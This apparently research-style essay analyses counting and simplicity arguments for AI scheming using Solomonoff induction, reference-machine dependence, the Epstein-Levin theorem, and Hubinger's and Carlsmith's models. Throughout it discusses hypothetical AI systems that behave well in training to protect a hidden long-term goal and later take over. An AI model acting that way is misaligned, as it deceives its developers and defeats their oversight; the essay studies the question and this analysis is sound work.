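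A third commenter proposed that having very many codes is one way of being simple, and that the weighted total of the codes is the better measure of simplicity. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly builds the prior from the probability of sampling a hypothesis, without using shortest programs. On a universal machine, the weighted total and the shortest program length give measures of simplicity that differ by at most $c$ bits, so the choice between them matters only to an argument with a very small margin.

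Bushnaq asked the question because of neural networks, where the prior over parameters is often uniform and simple functions seem to be favoured because more parameter settings implement them. The calculation shows how a uniform prior over a fixed number of bits can favour simplicity. It assumes that a short program leaves the remaining bits free to take any value, and only experiments can show whether a network's spare parameters behave that way.

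### Are fair coin flips a form of indifference?

One critic of counting arguments, who co-wrote the 2024 essay against them, told Hubinger that "indifference" is a misnomer for a count of infinite bit strings. Infinitely many strings can't all have the same positive probability, and the critic thought that weighting programs by length builds in substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the weights aren't an assumption, because the exponential preference for short programs follows from the fair coin flips that fill the machine's tape. The critic already knew this derivation but still wouldn't call it indifference, because requiring the program to stop introduces an exponentially strong bias towards short programs. The critic allowed that this might become a dispute about terminology.

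As Antunes and colleagues describe the machine, its program tape holds an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the program is whatever the machine has read by the time it stops. A program therefore corresponds to every tape that begins with it, and each bit added to the program halves the share of such tapes. The machine never reads the rest of the tape, which is endless padding. This is Bushnaq's uniform prior without the maximum length.

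Hubinger is right about where the exponent comes from. Discarding the tapes on which the machine never stops doesn't favor short programs, since it raises the probability of every remaining output by the same factor. But treating all bits alike doesn't make all goals equally likely, because the goal a tape produces depends on which machine reads it, and the coin flips don't determine the machine.

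The coin does not even have to be fair. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reviews a theorem about the version of the prior that covers unending sequences. If the coin lands on 1 three times out of four, a program's probability depends on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length. Yet pairing this coin with suitable universal machines gives exactly the same set of priors as a fair coin does, because a different machine can compensate for the bias. Sterkenburg takes this to weaken the prior's connection with both short descriptions and the principle of indifference.

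The equal chances of 0 and 1 don't independently support the odds between two goals. Whether those odds are reasonable depends on the reference machine.

### How far the reference machine can move the answer

The constant $c$ is the same for every goal on a given machine, but it still leaves a lot of freedom, as a small change to the machine shows.

We can modify any universal machine to favour one catastrophic goal $b$ that is compatible with good behaviour in training. The new machine reads one bit first. If the bit is 1, it outputs $b$ and stops. If the bit is 0, it runs the rest of the tape as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal because it can run any of the old machine's programs with a 0 in front. The goal $b$ now has a one-bit program, which gives it a probability of at least one half, while every other goal's shortest program grows by only one bit.

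Suppose that on the old machine $b$ is the only catastrophic goal that would pass training, with a probability of $2^{-120}$, and that the harmless goals that would pass have a combined probability of $2^{-100}$. Given that training has left one of these goals, the chance of catastrophe is about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. On the new machine $b$ has a probability of about $2^{-1}$ and the harmless goals have a combined probability of $2^{-101}$, so catastrophe is nearly certain. Reserving the one-bit code for a harmless goal that would pass training makes a harmless outcome nearly certain instead.

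| Reference machine | Chance that the goal is catastrophic, given good behaviour in training |
|---|---|
| The original | about $2^{-20}$ |
| One-bit code for the catastrophic goal | about $1 - 2^{-100}$ |
| One-bit code for a harmless goal | about $2^{-120}$ |

The choice of machine can make the probability of $b$ before training as close to 1 as anyone likes. If a machine runs ordinary programs only after reading $k$ zeros, and outputs $b$ as soon as it meets a 1 among the first $k$ bits, then $b$ has a probability of at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. So unless someone restricts the choice of machine, a simplicity-weighted prior makes catastrophe likely on some universal machines and unlikely on others.

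All of this is consistent with the rule that changing machines alters $K(x)$ by at most a fixed number of bits. To imitate the new machine, the old one needs a program that contains a description of $b$, which takes about 120 bits, so the fixed number is as large as the goal that the argument is about. Sterkenburg makes the general point about sequences of data. If two machines are fixed in advance, their complexities per bit converge as a sequence gets longer, but if the sequence is fixed and the machines can vary, the ratio between its two probabilities "can be literally anything".

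### Why training data may not wash this out

A Bayesian would normally reply that the starting point stops mattering once there is enough evidence. The evidence enters through the formula

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}.$$

If each new observation is twice as likely under A as under B, a hundred observations cancel a prior disadvantage of $2^{100}$. If A and B always make the data equally likely, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many observations there are, so the final odds equal the prior odds set by the reference machine.

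Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it has been observed and is green, or if it has not yet been observed and is blue. Every green emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The green hypothesis seems simpler, just as a program that prints 0 forever is shorter in an ordinary programming language than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. But which program is shorter depends on the operations built into the language. Neth distinguishes a "natural" universal machine, on which the constant sequence is simpler, from a "gruesome" one, on which the sequence that switches is simpler. After ten 0s, the prediction is another 0 on the natural machine and a 1 on the gruesome one.

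Defenders of the universal prior can cite a theorem that any two universal priors almost surely come to agree in their predictions as data accumulate. This holds because neither gives zero probability to anything the other allows. Neth accepts the theorem but points out that it guarantees nothing about the short run. In the example, nothing can resolve the disagreement until the eleventh bit arrives.

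A schemer is a grue-like hypothesis, since it behaves differently from an aligned AI only after training, when it has a good opportunity. Only that difference in behaviour would tell the two apart, so convergence after it appears doesn't help anyone who wanted to know the odds beforehand. Developers can try to bring out the difference early, for example by making the AI believe that such an opportunity has come. If that works, the odds given by the formula start to change, which they can't do on data that a schemer and an aligned AI fit equally well.

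### Is there a natural machine?

The obvious defence is to rule out machines like the rigged one above. It has an extra piece that nobody needs, and it would compute just as well without it. The complaint can even be made precise. If the original machine can imitate another with $s$ extra bits, then for every goal

$$m_{\text{original}}(x) \ge 2^{-s} \, m_{\text{other}}(x).$$

The other machine can raise $b$ from $2^{-120}$ to one half only if it differs from the original by at least 119 bits. So a machine that is simple to describe can't have a large hidden bias towards a complicated goal.

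This seems the best argument for taking ordinary machines seriously, and it explains why few people worry about the rigged ones. Its weakness is that "simple to describe" again depends on a reference machine. On the rigged machine, imitating the original takes one bit, and $b$ is the simplest thing there is. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists "Is complexity objective?" as an unsolved problem, because the choice of universal machine is a free parameter in what was meant to be a formal version of Occam's razor. Proponents are often less concerned about this. In an encyclopedia article on the subject, Legg and Vitanyi say the prior's main drawback is that no algorithm can compute it.

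Neth argues that the standard replies to these two problems undermine each other. The reply to the choice of machine is that universal priors converge in the long run. The reply to uncomputability is to use a computable approximation, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. But computable approximations don't have to converge with one another.

The reason is an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable rule that predicts the next bit, we can construct a sequence that defeats it. The first bit is 0, and each later bit is 1 if the rule gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. After the first bit, the rule never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance, so it assigns the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$ and the whole sequence a probability of zero. The sequence is computable because the rule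 is. Every computable prior therefore assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. They may then disagree for ever, and Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that shared evidence can even drive such priors towards maximal disagreement.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to exclude the same patterns would restore agreement, but only by assuming in advance that those patterns don't occur, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. Neth also considers an agent that holds the true universal prior and uses approximations only as a calculating aid, but doubts that any physical agent, human or artificial, can hold a prior it could never compute. A neural network's inductive bias is likewise the bias of a process that runs on a computer, so the ideal prior's long-run guarantees don't automatically apply to it.

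Sterkenburg raises a different objection to treating real learning methods as approximations of the ideal. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of finite limits that make the method count as an approximation. So the statement that training approximates the universal prior has no content until someone names the machine. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine, but they have to come from outside the theory, which justifies all universal machines equally. He adds that they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". His earlier article *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) denied that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity. On his account, the theory's characteristic assumption is only that the patterns in the data are computable.

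This criticism helps a counting argument more than it damages it. The argument needs a machine that resembles the training process, so that its short programs are the functions a given network learns easily. The machine doesn't have to be philosophically natural. For instance, some networks might represent smooth curves easily, and a suitable machine would then have short programs for smooth curves. Finding such a machine is a hard empirical task, but defining "simpler goal" this way means that evidence could help determine which goals are simpler.

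Until someone does that, there is a rough test for whether a claimed advantage depends on the machine. Suppose the first machine can imitate the second with $s$ extra bits, and the second can imitate the first with $t$. Switching from the first to the second can raise a goal's probability by a factor of at most $2^s$ or lower it by at most $2^t$, so the odds between two goals can shift by at most $2^{s+t}$. If each machine needs 500 bits to imitate the other, a goal that is 10,000 bits simpler on one keeps an advantage of at least about 9,000 bits on the other. A goal that is only ten bits simpler may end up hundreds of bits more complicated. If the schemers' advantage is only ten bits, the smaller of Hubinger's two examples, the choice of machine could easily reverse the conclusion.

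## Compare the whole class of misaligned goals with the aligned class

The coding theorem gives the probability of a single goal, but a counting argument concerns a whole class $D$, whose probability is the sum over its members:

$$m(D) = \sum_{x \in D} m(x).$$

The class of all 1,000-bit strings has $2^{1000}$ members. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the number 1,000 on the reference machine. Nearly all of these strings are patternless, so the shortest program for a typical one contains the length and then every bit, about 1,020 bits in total. The class as a whole then has a probability of about $2^{1000} \times 2^{-1020} = 2^{-20}$. A string of 1,000 zeros needs only the length and a short instruction to print zeros, so that single string also has a probability of about $2^{-20}$, apart from a constant factor for the instruction.

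The same thing happens at every length. Take any program that outputs an $n$-bit string and put a fixed instruction in front of it that changes every bit of the output to 0. The new program outputs $n$ zeros. If the instruction is $d$ bits long, then

$$m(n \text{ zeros}) \ge 2^{-d} \, m(\text{all } n\text{-bit strings}).$$

If $d$ is 10, the whole class is at most 1,024 times as probable as the string of zeros, whether $n$ is a thousand or a billion. The number of members doesn't affect this bound because picking one of $2^n$ strings takes $n$ bits, and each bit halves the probability of the string picked.

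### Sets have simple members

Unlike the class of all $n$-bit strings, a class of misaligned goals might not contain a very simple member. Suppose there are $2^{45}$ misaligned goals, about 35 trillion, and the shortest program for each is 80 bits long. Together they have a probability of about $2^{45} \times 2^{-80} = 2^{-35}$. If the only aligned goal has a 40-bit program, its probability is about $2^{-40}$. The misaligned class is then about 32 times as likely as the aligned goal, although each of its members is about a trillion times less likely. A counting argument adds something to a simplicity argument only if the number of misaligned goals makes up for their longer programs in this way.

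In *Sets Have Simple Members*, Epstein and Levin (2011) raise the same worry about Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. The simplest hypothesis has the highest probability, but its probability could still be negligible compared with the combined probability of the complicated ones. They prove that this can't happen "except as a purely mathematical construction".

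Their theorem covers any finite set $D$. It uses the halting sequence $\mathcal{H}$, an infinite string that records, for every program, whether it ever stops. No algorithm can compute this string. Let $I(D : \mathcal{H})$ be the number of bits by which the shortest description of $D$ shrinks when the machine can look things up in $\mathcal{H}$. If $s = -\log_2 m(D)$ and $j = I(D : \mathcal{H})$, then

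$$s \;\le\; \min_{x \in D} K(x) \;\le\; s + j + O(\log(s + j)).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a set is at least as probable as its simplest member. The right-hand inequality is the theorem. If $D$ carries little information about the halting sequence, its simplest member has a description of about $s$ bits and is nearly as probable as the whole set. Such a set with a probability of $2^{-35}$ should therefore contain a goal of about 35 bits, which on its own would be more probable than the 40-bit aligned goal.

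Trying to build the 35 trillion goals shows where the halting sequence comes in. Suppose we choose 35 bits at random and take every 80-bit string that begins with them. This gives $2^{45}$ strings with the right total, but one of them is the 35 random bits followed by 45 zeros, and a program of little more than 35 bits prints it. To remove every string that has an unusually short program, we have to know which short programs will eventually stop and print one of the strings, and which will run forever. Epstein and Levin use sets of this kind to show that their bound can't be improved by much. The set that remains has about 45 bits of information about $\mathcal{H}$, which added to the original 35 makes 80.

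Such sets are called exotic because, according to *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (Levin, 2014), there is no natural or artificial way to generate them. This is partly a thesis about the physical world, but the coding theorem supports it for computers. If a $q$-bit program uses coin flips to produce a set, the chance that the set has more than $q + k$ bits of information about $\mathcal{H}$ is at most about $2^{-k}$. For example, a 100-bit program has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a set with more than 120 bits of this information.

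### Why a probable set contains a simple member

The proof builds a short list that shares at least one member with nearly every probable set. The set must be stochastic, which *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) informally explains as being a typical draw from some simple probability distribution. Let $Q$ be that distribution, and suppose for now that each set it can produce has probability $2^{-35}$ under the prior.

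1. Draw $20 \times 2^{35}$ objects at random from the prior. Each has a chance of $2^{-35}$ of landing in any given set, so the chance that they all miss it is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion.
2. Some list of that length must therefore miss no more than about two in a billion of the sets that $Q$ produces. A program that has $Q$ can search for the first such list.
3. If $D$ had no member on the list, it would be one of these rare exceptions, and so not a typical draw from $Q$.
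4. So $D$ has a member on the list. Its position on the list takes about 40 bits to state, and the only other cost is describing $Q$ and the search.

We can't compute the universal prior, only approximate it from below with running totals that grow, so a set may become probable after the list is finished. The full proof therefore adds to the list as the totals grow. At each step, the best available addition is at least as good as the average one, which Levin marks as the key point.

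The cost of describing $Q$ is important when the numbers are as small as they are here. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) gives a bound with every term written out. If it takes $\alpha$ bits to describe $Q$ and $\beta$ measures how untypical $D$ is, some member has

$$K(x) < s + \alpha + 2\log\beta + K(s) + 2\log K(s) + c.$$

If $s = 35$, $\alpha = 50$, $\beta = 16$ and $K(s) = 10$, the bound is about 110 bits plus a constant. This is no help, since every goal in the example already has an 80-bit program, so "about 35 bits" is imprecise. In the same example scaled up a thousandfold, $2^{45{,}000}$ goals of 80,000 bits compete with an aligned goal of 40,000 bits. Even if $\alpha$ is 500 and $K(s)$ is 25, the bound is then about 35,540 bits plus the constant, and the set must contain a goal much simpler than the aligned one. Counting can still make an independent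 difference of tens or hundreds of bits, but not of thousands.

The simplest goal in a class is a good guide to the probability of the class, but the theorem doesn't imply that an AI would end up with that goal. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) adds that in sets that aren't exotic, simple members hold a large portion of the total probability, but "large" in this field ignores constant factors, which can be sizeable. Among the 1,000-bit strings, the all-zeros string might have one thousandth of the probability and the patternless strings nearly all the rest.

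### Is "misaligned goals" an ordinary set?

A set with a short description can't contain much information about anything, including the halting sequence $\mathcal{H}$. Suppose someone writes a 500-bit test for misalignment and applies it to every goal of up to a million bits. The resulting set is enormous, but describing it takes only 500 bits plus a few dozen for the length limit, so it contains at most about that much information about $\mathcal{H}$.

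An accurate test might be far longer than 500 bits, because it has to include a description of what people want. But a set is exotic only if its description, however long it is, encodes facts about which programs halt, and a description of human preferences seems unlikely to contain such facts.

A more realistic way to get an exotic set is to define misalignment by what an AI would ever do. Whether a goal would ever lead to a catastrophe is a question about an unlimited future, much like whether a program ever stops, and a list of all the right answers could contain a lot of information about $\mathcal{H}$. A deadline, such as no catastrophe within a thousand years, removes the problem in principle, since one could simulate each case up to the deadline.

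None of this undermines the theorem's conclusion for misaligned goals, because a set with plenty of halting information can still have simple members. A set must have that information only if it lacks simple members. People who make counting arguments always name simple goals, such as pursuing paperclips, staples or gold coins forever. A class of misaligned goals that left out all such goals would be very strange.

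So we can replace each class by its shortest member, if we allow for some error. Let $A$ be the length of the shortest aligned goal and $B$ the length of the shortest misaligned one. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the number of bits by which the other members raise each class above its shortest member. Then, up to the constant in the coding theorem,

$$2^{A - B - e_A} \;\le\; \frac{m(\text{misaligned})}{m(\text{aligned})} \;\le\; 2^{A - B + e_B}.$$

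If $A - B$ is 10,000 bits and the two errors are at most 100, misaligned goals are overwhelmingly more probable, but if $A - B$ is only 10 bits, errors of that size could make aligned goals more probable instead. This partly defends Hubinger's 2022 shortcut of using the simplest goal of each kind to represent the rest.

Summing probabilities also avoids the problem in Carlsmith's restaurant example, where the answer depended on whether one counted restaurants or cuisines. Splitting a class in two, or merging two classes, does not change the total probability.

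### Hubinger's formal version

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger set out a counting argument that grants his opponents the point about simplicity. As in his 2022 talk, the models differ only in their objective. The simplest aligned objective takes $a$ bits. A deceptive model needs some long-term objective, and it takes $l$ bits to specify that the objective is long-term and another $b$ bits to say which one it is. Hubinger assumes that

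$$l < a < l + b.$$

The simplest aligned objective is therefore simpler than the simplest deceptive one. But Hubinger counts infinite bit strings, and any string that starts with the right $l$ bits gives a deceptive model, whatever the next $b$ bits are. The deceptive class therefore has probability $2^{-l}$, which is larger than the aligned class's $2^{-a}$. Setting $l = 35$, $b = 45$ and $a = 40$ gives the earlier example, in which $2^{45}$ deceptive goals of 80 bits are together 32 times as probable as an aligned goal of 40 bits.

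The arithmetic is right, but the two assumptions can hardly both hold on a universal machine. Describing the set of deceptive goals takes only the $l$ bits and the number $b$. One member of the set is the $l$-bit opening followed by $b$ zeros, and a program for it doesn't have to list the zeros, so its length is about $l + K(b)$ plus a constant. With $l = 35{,}000$, $b = 45{,}000$ and $a = 40{,}000$, the shortest deceptive goal takes roughly 35,000 bits plus a few dozen, not 80,000. That makes it simpler than the aligned goal, so Hubinger has granted something that his other assumption rules out. Both assumptions can be true only if $a$ exceeds $l$ by no more than the number of bits needed to describe some simple filler.

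This doesn't hurt Hubinger's conclusion. In the same comment he says he would usually argue that the simplest deceptive objective is simpler than the simplest aligned one, and that $a$ is probably greater than $l + b$. But it means that his formal version and his simplicity argument are nearly the same argument, so they don't count as two separate reasons to expect deception.

The assumption that every filling works deserves more suspicion than it got in the discussion. Suppose only one in $2^{10}$ possible fillings gives a goal that an AI could pursue and that would make it play along in training. Programs of Hubinger's form then add up to $2^{-45}$ instead of $2^{-35}$, and the aligned goal is favored 32 to 1, unless some other kind of short program produces deceptive goals. Hubinger compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can catch bad reasoning but not false assumptions. One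 critic in the thread thought the symbols made his claims harder to evaluate, but here they make the assumption that matters easier to find.

### Are counting and simplicity the same argument?

Some defenders of counting arguments regard counting and simplicity as one idea described in two ways. Suppose an AI's code contains the words "the goal is", followed by a word from a dictionary. Someone making the counting argument would point out that the dictionary has many words besides "helpfulness". Someone making the simplicity argument would point out that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and that if the code stops after "is", the AI will take whatever comes next in memory as its goal.

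Suppose the opening takes 100 bits and the dictionary has $2^{17}$ (131,072) words. A particular word then has a probability of $2^{-117}$, and the whole dictionary has a probability of $2^{-100}$. We can get the ratio of $2^{17}$ by counting words or by subtracting lengths, but multiplying the two results would count the same factor twice.

However, only the description of the class is short, and no goal in the dictionary is simpler than helpfulness. Carlsmith warns against confusing a short description of a class with the simplicity of a goal in it. In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Calling the first hypothesis simpler only means that it was more probable to begin with. Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemer-like goals simple mean only that training needs less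 work to reach any one of them.

The theorem of Epstein and Levin connects the two meanings when the prior is universal, because an ordinary class that is probable then has a member that is easy to describe. Other priors don't guarantee this connection. If a network stored its goal as a 17-bit index into a dictionary and every index were equally likely, the probability of a class would depend only on how many words it contained. Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, proves a version of the theorem for any prior that can be written as a finite table, with description lengths measured by a machine that has the table. This version still guarantees that a probable class has a simple member, such as the first word in the dictionary, but when all words are equally likely, that member is no more probable than the rest.

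Anyone who claims that counting adds to the argument from simplicity has to argue that training is more like drawing at random from entries in a fixed format than like sampling from the universal prior. This is a claim about networks that evidence could support or undermine.

### Goals that are neither aligned nor deceptive

Hubinger's model has only two classes. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had restated the argument more clearly, objected that the model assumes only one objective does well enough in training without being long-term. There may be many, because a capable AI will represent lots of things that nearly always coincide with reward, and it could try just as hard for any of them. Several such objectives would multiply their class's probability by some factor, just as many fillings do for the deceptive class.

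Greenblatt accepted that these objectives might not deserve the name "aligned", since they would lead to different behaviour in new situations. But he said an AI with one of them wouldn't be deceptive and might be safe enough in practice, for instance if it cared only about the near future and had no reason to wait for a chance to take over. Hubinger fully agreed. He said he had chosen the simplest possible model to show that counting arguments are consistent with networks that generalise well, and that more realistic assumptions quickly make the mathematics messy.

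Comparing whole classes can change the answer a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 33 bits to specify "some short-term stand-in for reward" and that the remaining bits can be anything.

| Class | Bits needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the intended goal | 40 | 0.6% |
| Short-term stand-ins for reward | 33 | 79.5% |
| Long-term goals that lead to deception | 35 | 19.9% |

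More than 99 percent of the probability is on goals that the developers didn't intend, but only a fifth is on deception. If the stand-ins needed 38 bits instead of 33, deception would have about 86 percent. A counting argument can therefore be a good argument that the goal will be slightly wrong but a weak argument that the AI will scheme. It is easy to infer the second conclusion from the first because both are about "misaligned goals".

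### The shortest aligned goal against the shortest misaligned one

The difference in length looks enormous if the intended goal is "act in accordance with human values" and those values take, say, a million bits to write out, while "gold coins, for ever" takes a hundred. A prior that halves with every extra bit would then make the coin goal about $2^{999{,}900}$ times as probable as the intended one.

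Developers may be aiming at a much simpler goal, though. Carlsmith points out that if they train an AI to get gold coins during an episode, the intended goal may be about as simple as any schemer's. Hubinger himself has suggested, with others, that "minimise next-token prediction error" (guess the next piece of text as well as possible) can be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is part of why he worries less about models that only learn to predict text. Another participant in the thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* found this hard to believe, because it seems to imply that collecting the text by a tidy rule, such as taking every page linked from a Reddit post with more than three upvotes, would make deception considerably less likely than collecting it the messy way laboratories do now.

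More importantly, as Carlsmith argues, a capable model has to represent such concepts anyway, so the two descriptions should start from the same world model. Epstein states the rule for splitting a description in this way. If $w$ is the world model and $g$ the goal, then, up to a constant,

$$K(w, g) = K(w) + K(g \mid w),$$

where $K(g \mid w)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $g$ when the machine already has $w$ (and, strictly, the number $K(w)$). The term $K(w)$ is the same for both AIs and cancels. If the world model contains the intended goal as a concept, $K(g \mid w)$ is the cost of pointing to that concept and the million bits disappear from the comparison. If it contains only something close, such as what human raters tend to approve of, a bare pointer gives a near miss, and the aligned description needs extra bits to correct it.

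Carlsmith compares pointing to a simple concept, pleasure, with pointing to a more complicated one, *wabi-sabi*, the appreciation in Japanese aesthetics of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but he sees no obvious reason why "go for that" should be longer when "that" is *wabi-sabi*. It could be longer if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simple ones first. If pleasure were entry 15 and *wabi-sabi* were entry 125,355, their numbers would take 4 and 17 binary digits.

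He thinks this is probably the best way to run a simplicity argument for scheming, provided nobody takes the database too seriously. If the intended goal is at entry 12,634 and reward is at entry 35,364, training could get a shorter pointer from any long-term goal among the first hundred entries. Those pointers take at most 7 binary digits, compared with 14 for the intended goal and 16 for reward. This favors schemers because almost any entry could serve as a schemer's goal.

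### What fifty bits are worth

Carlsmith then bounds the advantage. Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ (about a thousand trillion) concepts that could serve as goals, so a 50-bit number is enough to label each one. If the intended goal's pointer has roughly average length and each bit takes one parameter, even the simplest schemer saves at most 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and he concludes that the differences in simplicity may be very small.

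Under the universal prior they would be gigantic, since 50 bits are worth odds of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$ to one. Counting gives the same figure, because there are $2^{50}$ concepts to point at and only one is the intended goal. Whether 50 parameters are a trifle or decisive therefore depends on how strongly training favours a saving of one bit. If each bit saved multiplies the odds by $2^r$, then:

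| Strength of the preference, $r$ | Odds from 50 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 (the universal prior) | about $10^{15}$ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 to 1 |

Carlsmith's way of measuring the saving reflects why he thinks training might favour simplicity. An AI that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others that earn reward. But 50 spare parameters in a trillion would add almost no reward, so on that account $r$ is tiny. He allows that there may also be a bias towards simple functions before any reward comes in, in which case the size of the model wouldn't necessarily make the preference for simplicity weak.

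He also doubts whether a bias toward simplicity would extend to goals. A learning method that prefers simple patterns may work well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is right, there is no true goal for the AI to discover, so this explanation gives no reason to expect simple goals. The bias might still extend to goals out of something like habit.

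A strong preference for simple goals also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce an AI that wants hydrogen, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and notes that in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to training, such as wanting gold things for ever. Summing over the class changes the prediction somewhat, since the AI might well get an arbitrary goal from the database instead of the simplest one, but that goal would have no more to do with gold coins than hydrogen does.

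Training plausibly makes some concepts prominent and so gives them short pointers, but nothing is more prominent in training than the intended goal and the reward. If the intended goal were among the 16 most prominent concepts, a pointer to it would take about 4 bits, so a shorter pointer could favor a schemer by odds of at most 16 to 1.

Strong simplicity pressure might remove the motive for scheming. A scheming AI plays along in training to protect its goal, but if training keeps simplifying that goal, the goal won't survive whatever the AI does. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the AI might still play along in case it is the kind of model the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why an AI would believe it is that kind of model if it can tell that simpler goals are available.

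Belrose and Pope also attack simplicity arguments with a second parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In this parody, overfitting is simpler than generalising, so training should prefer it, because an overfitting network can do something trivial outside the training set, such as always answering zero, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. This parody is weaker than the one about counting functions because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function doesn't seem simple. In the addition example, a program that answers zero everywhere else still has to store the training answers, which takes far more bits than the rule for addition.

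The comparison of pointers also leaves out the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could take extra parameters as well as extra time, and he gives it more weight than the simplicity of the goal. Even at his upper estimate of the simplicity advantage, 51 extra parameters would cancel it.

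## Check whether the goal is a finite object: unending outputs and time limits

The coding theorem covers finite texts that a program prints before it stops. "Gold coins, for ever" is a finite text, though it describes an endless project. But people worry about what an AI would do, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't determine which goal to write down. We could avoid this problem by identifying the goal with the AI's whole policy, its answer to every possible input. If inputs can have any length, the policy is an endless list of answers.

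Two programs then have the same goal if they give the same answer to every input, and no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose program A answers "no" to every number, while program B answers "yes" to a number $n$ if a third program stops within $n$ steps and "no" otherwise. A and B behave alike exactly when the third program runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs for ever.

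The proof of the coding theorem adds up the weights of the programs that print the same text. This step fails for whole policies because two programs that agree on the first million inputs may differ on the next one, so running them never shows that their weights should be added together.

### Endless inputs do no harm

An unlimited supply of inputs isn't a problem in itself. The machine in the finite theorem reads an endless tape of coin flips, but the theorem still holds because each output is finite.

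A real AI also has a limit on the length of its input. A language model that reads at most a million tokens (pieces of words), from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ different inputs of full length. If the model's answers don't depend on chance, the table of all its answers is therefore a finite text, and the coding theorem applies to it with the same constant as to any other text. The shortest program for the table can contain the model's code, the length limit and an instruction to try every input, instead of a list of the answers.

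Another option is to measure the complexity of the answers alone. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025) treats every second bit of a string as an answer to the bits before it, and measures the length of the shortest program that supplies each answer before it sees the next question. The paper restates a coding theorem for rules that give the answers computable probabilities, in which the loss doesn't grow with the length of the exchange. It then proves a version for programs with limited memory.

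So someone who counts the policies of a particular deployed system can work with only finite objects. An argument about what an AI would ever do has no time limit, so it requires a theory of unending outputs.

### Openings instead of whole outputs

A program can't finish printing an endless output, but it can print any finite opening of it. The theory therefore uses a machine that writes its output one bit at a time and never erases a bit. The continuous a priori probability of a string $x$, written $M(x)$, is the chance that the output of a random program begins with $x$:

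$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x \text{ and perhaps more}} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

The sum excludes any program whose beginning alone already prints $x$. The monotone complexity $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program in the sum.

Unlike the probability of a finite text, the probability of a beginning includes the probabilities of its continuations. An output that begins with 010 or 011 also begins with 01, so $M(01)$ is at least $M(010) + M(011)$. Barmpalias and Shen explain in *The Kučera-Gács Theorem Revisited by Levin* that any difference is the probability that the output is 01 and nothing ever follows.

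A program that prints exactly a million zeros and then stops must contain the number one million in some form, but a program whose output only has to begin with a million zeros can print zeros forever. Shen and colleagues prove that an endless output is computable exactly when the monotone complexity of its prefixes stays below some fixed number. So if an AI follows one fixed program, the monotone complexity of its output stays bounded however long people watch it.

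The shortest program that prints exactly $x$ and then nothing more, without signalling that it has finished, is a poor basis for defining a goal. *Program Size Complexity for Possibly Infinite Computations* (Becher, Figueira and colleagues, 2004) shows that no algorithm can approximate the length of this program from above, although this is possible for ordinary description length. Adding a single bit to $x$ can also increase the length enormously. For any computable function $f$, there is a string of zeros with a description of $h$ bits such that adding a 1 at the end raises the length above $f(h)$.

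### Why nested outputs waste space

Levin conjectured that $Km(x)$ and $-\log_2 M(x)$ differ by at most a constant, as the corresponding quantities do for finite texts. Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). The way the earlier proof assigns codewords keeps it from extending to this case.

In that proof, as a text's total grows, it gets a new, longer stretch of the line from 0 to 1, and so a shorter codeword. Gács assigns these stretches one after another, and their positions don't matter because the proof treats each text as a separate object. With unending outputs, the space for 010 must lie inside the space for 01, and 01 has a short program only if its space contains a single long stretch.

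Gács turned the difficulty into a game between a User, who keeps asking for memory, and a Server, who has to provide it and can never take it back. Shen and colleagues retell it with a company that needs office space. Suppose every division of the company has two teams, a room holds two teams, and a division's space counts only if it is in one piece. The head office first asks for half a room for one team in each division. The building manager can respond in two ways:

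- If the manager leaves the other half of a room empty, the company has used a whole room to meet a request for half of one.
- If the manager fills it with a team from another division, the head office asks for half a room for the first division's second team. That division now needs a whole room in one piece, and its old half can't grow, so the manager has to open a new room. The division has used one and a half rooms to meet a request for one.

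Either way the company uses at least 1.5 times the space it asked for. The head office can make this factor as large as it likes by nesting these games, with teams inside teams. If the factor is $2^c$, some opening's shortest program is about $c$ bits longer than its probability implies, so the gap has no upper limit.

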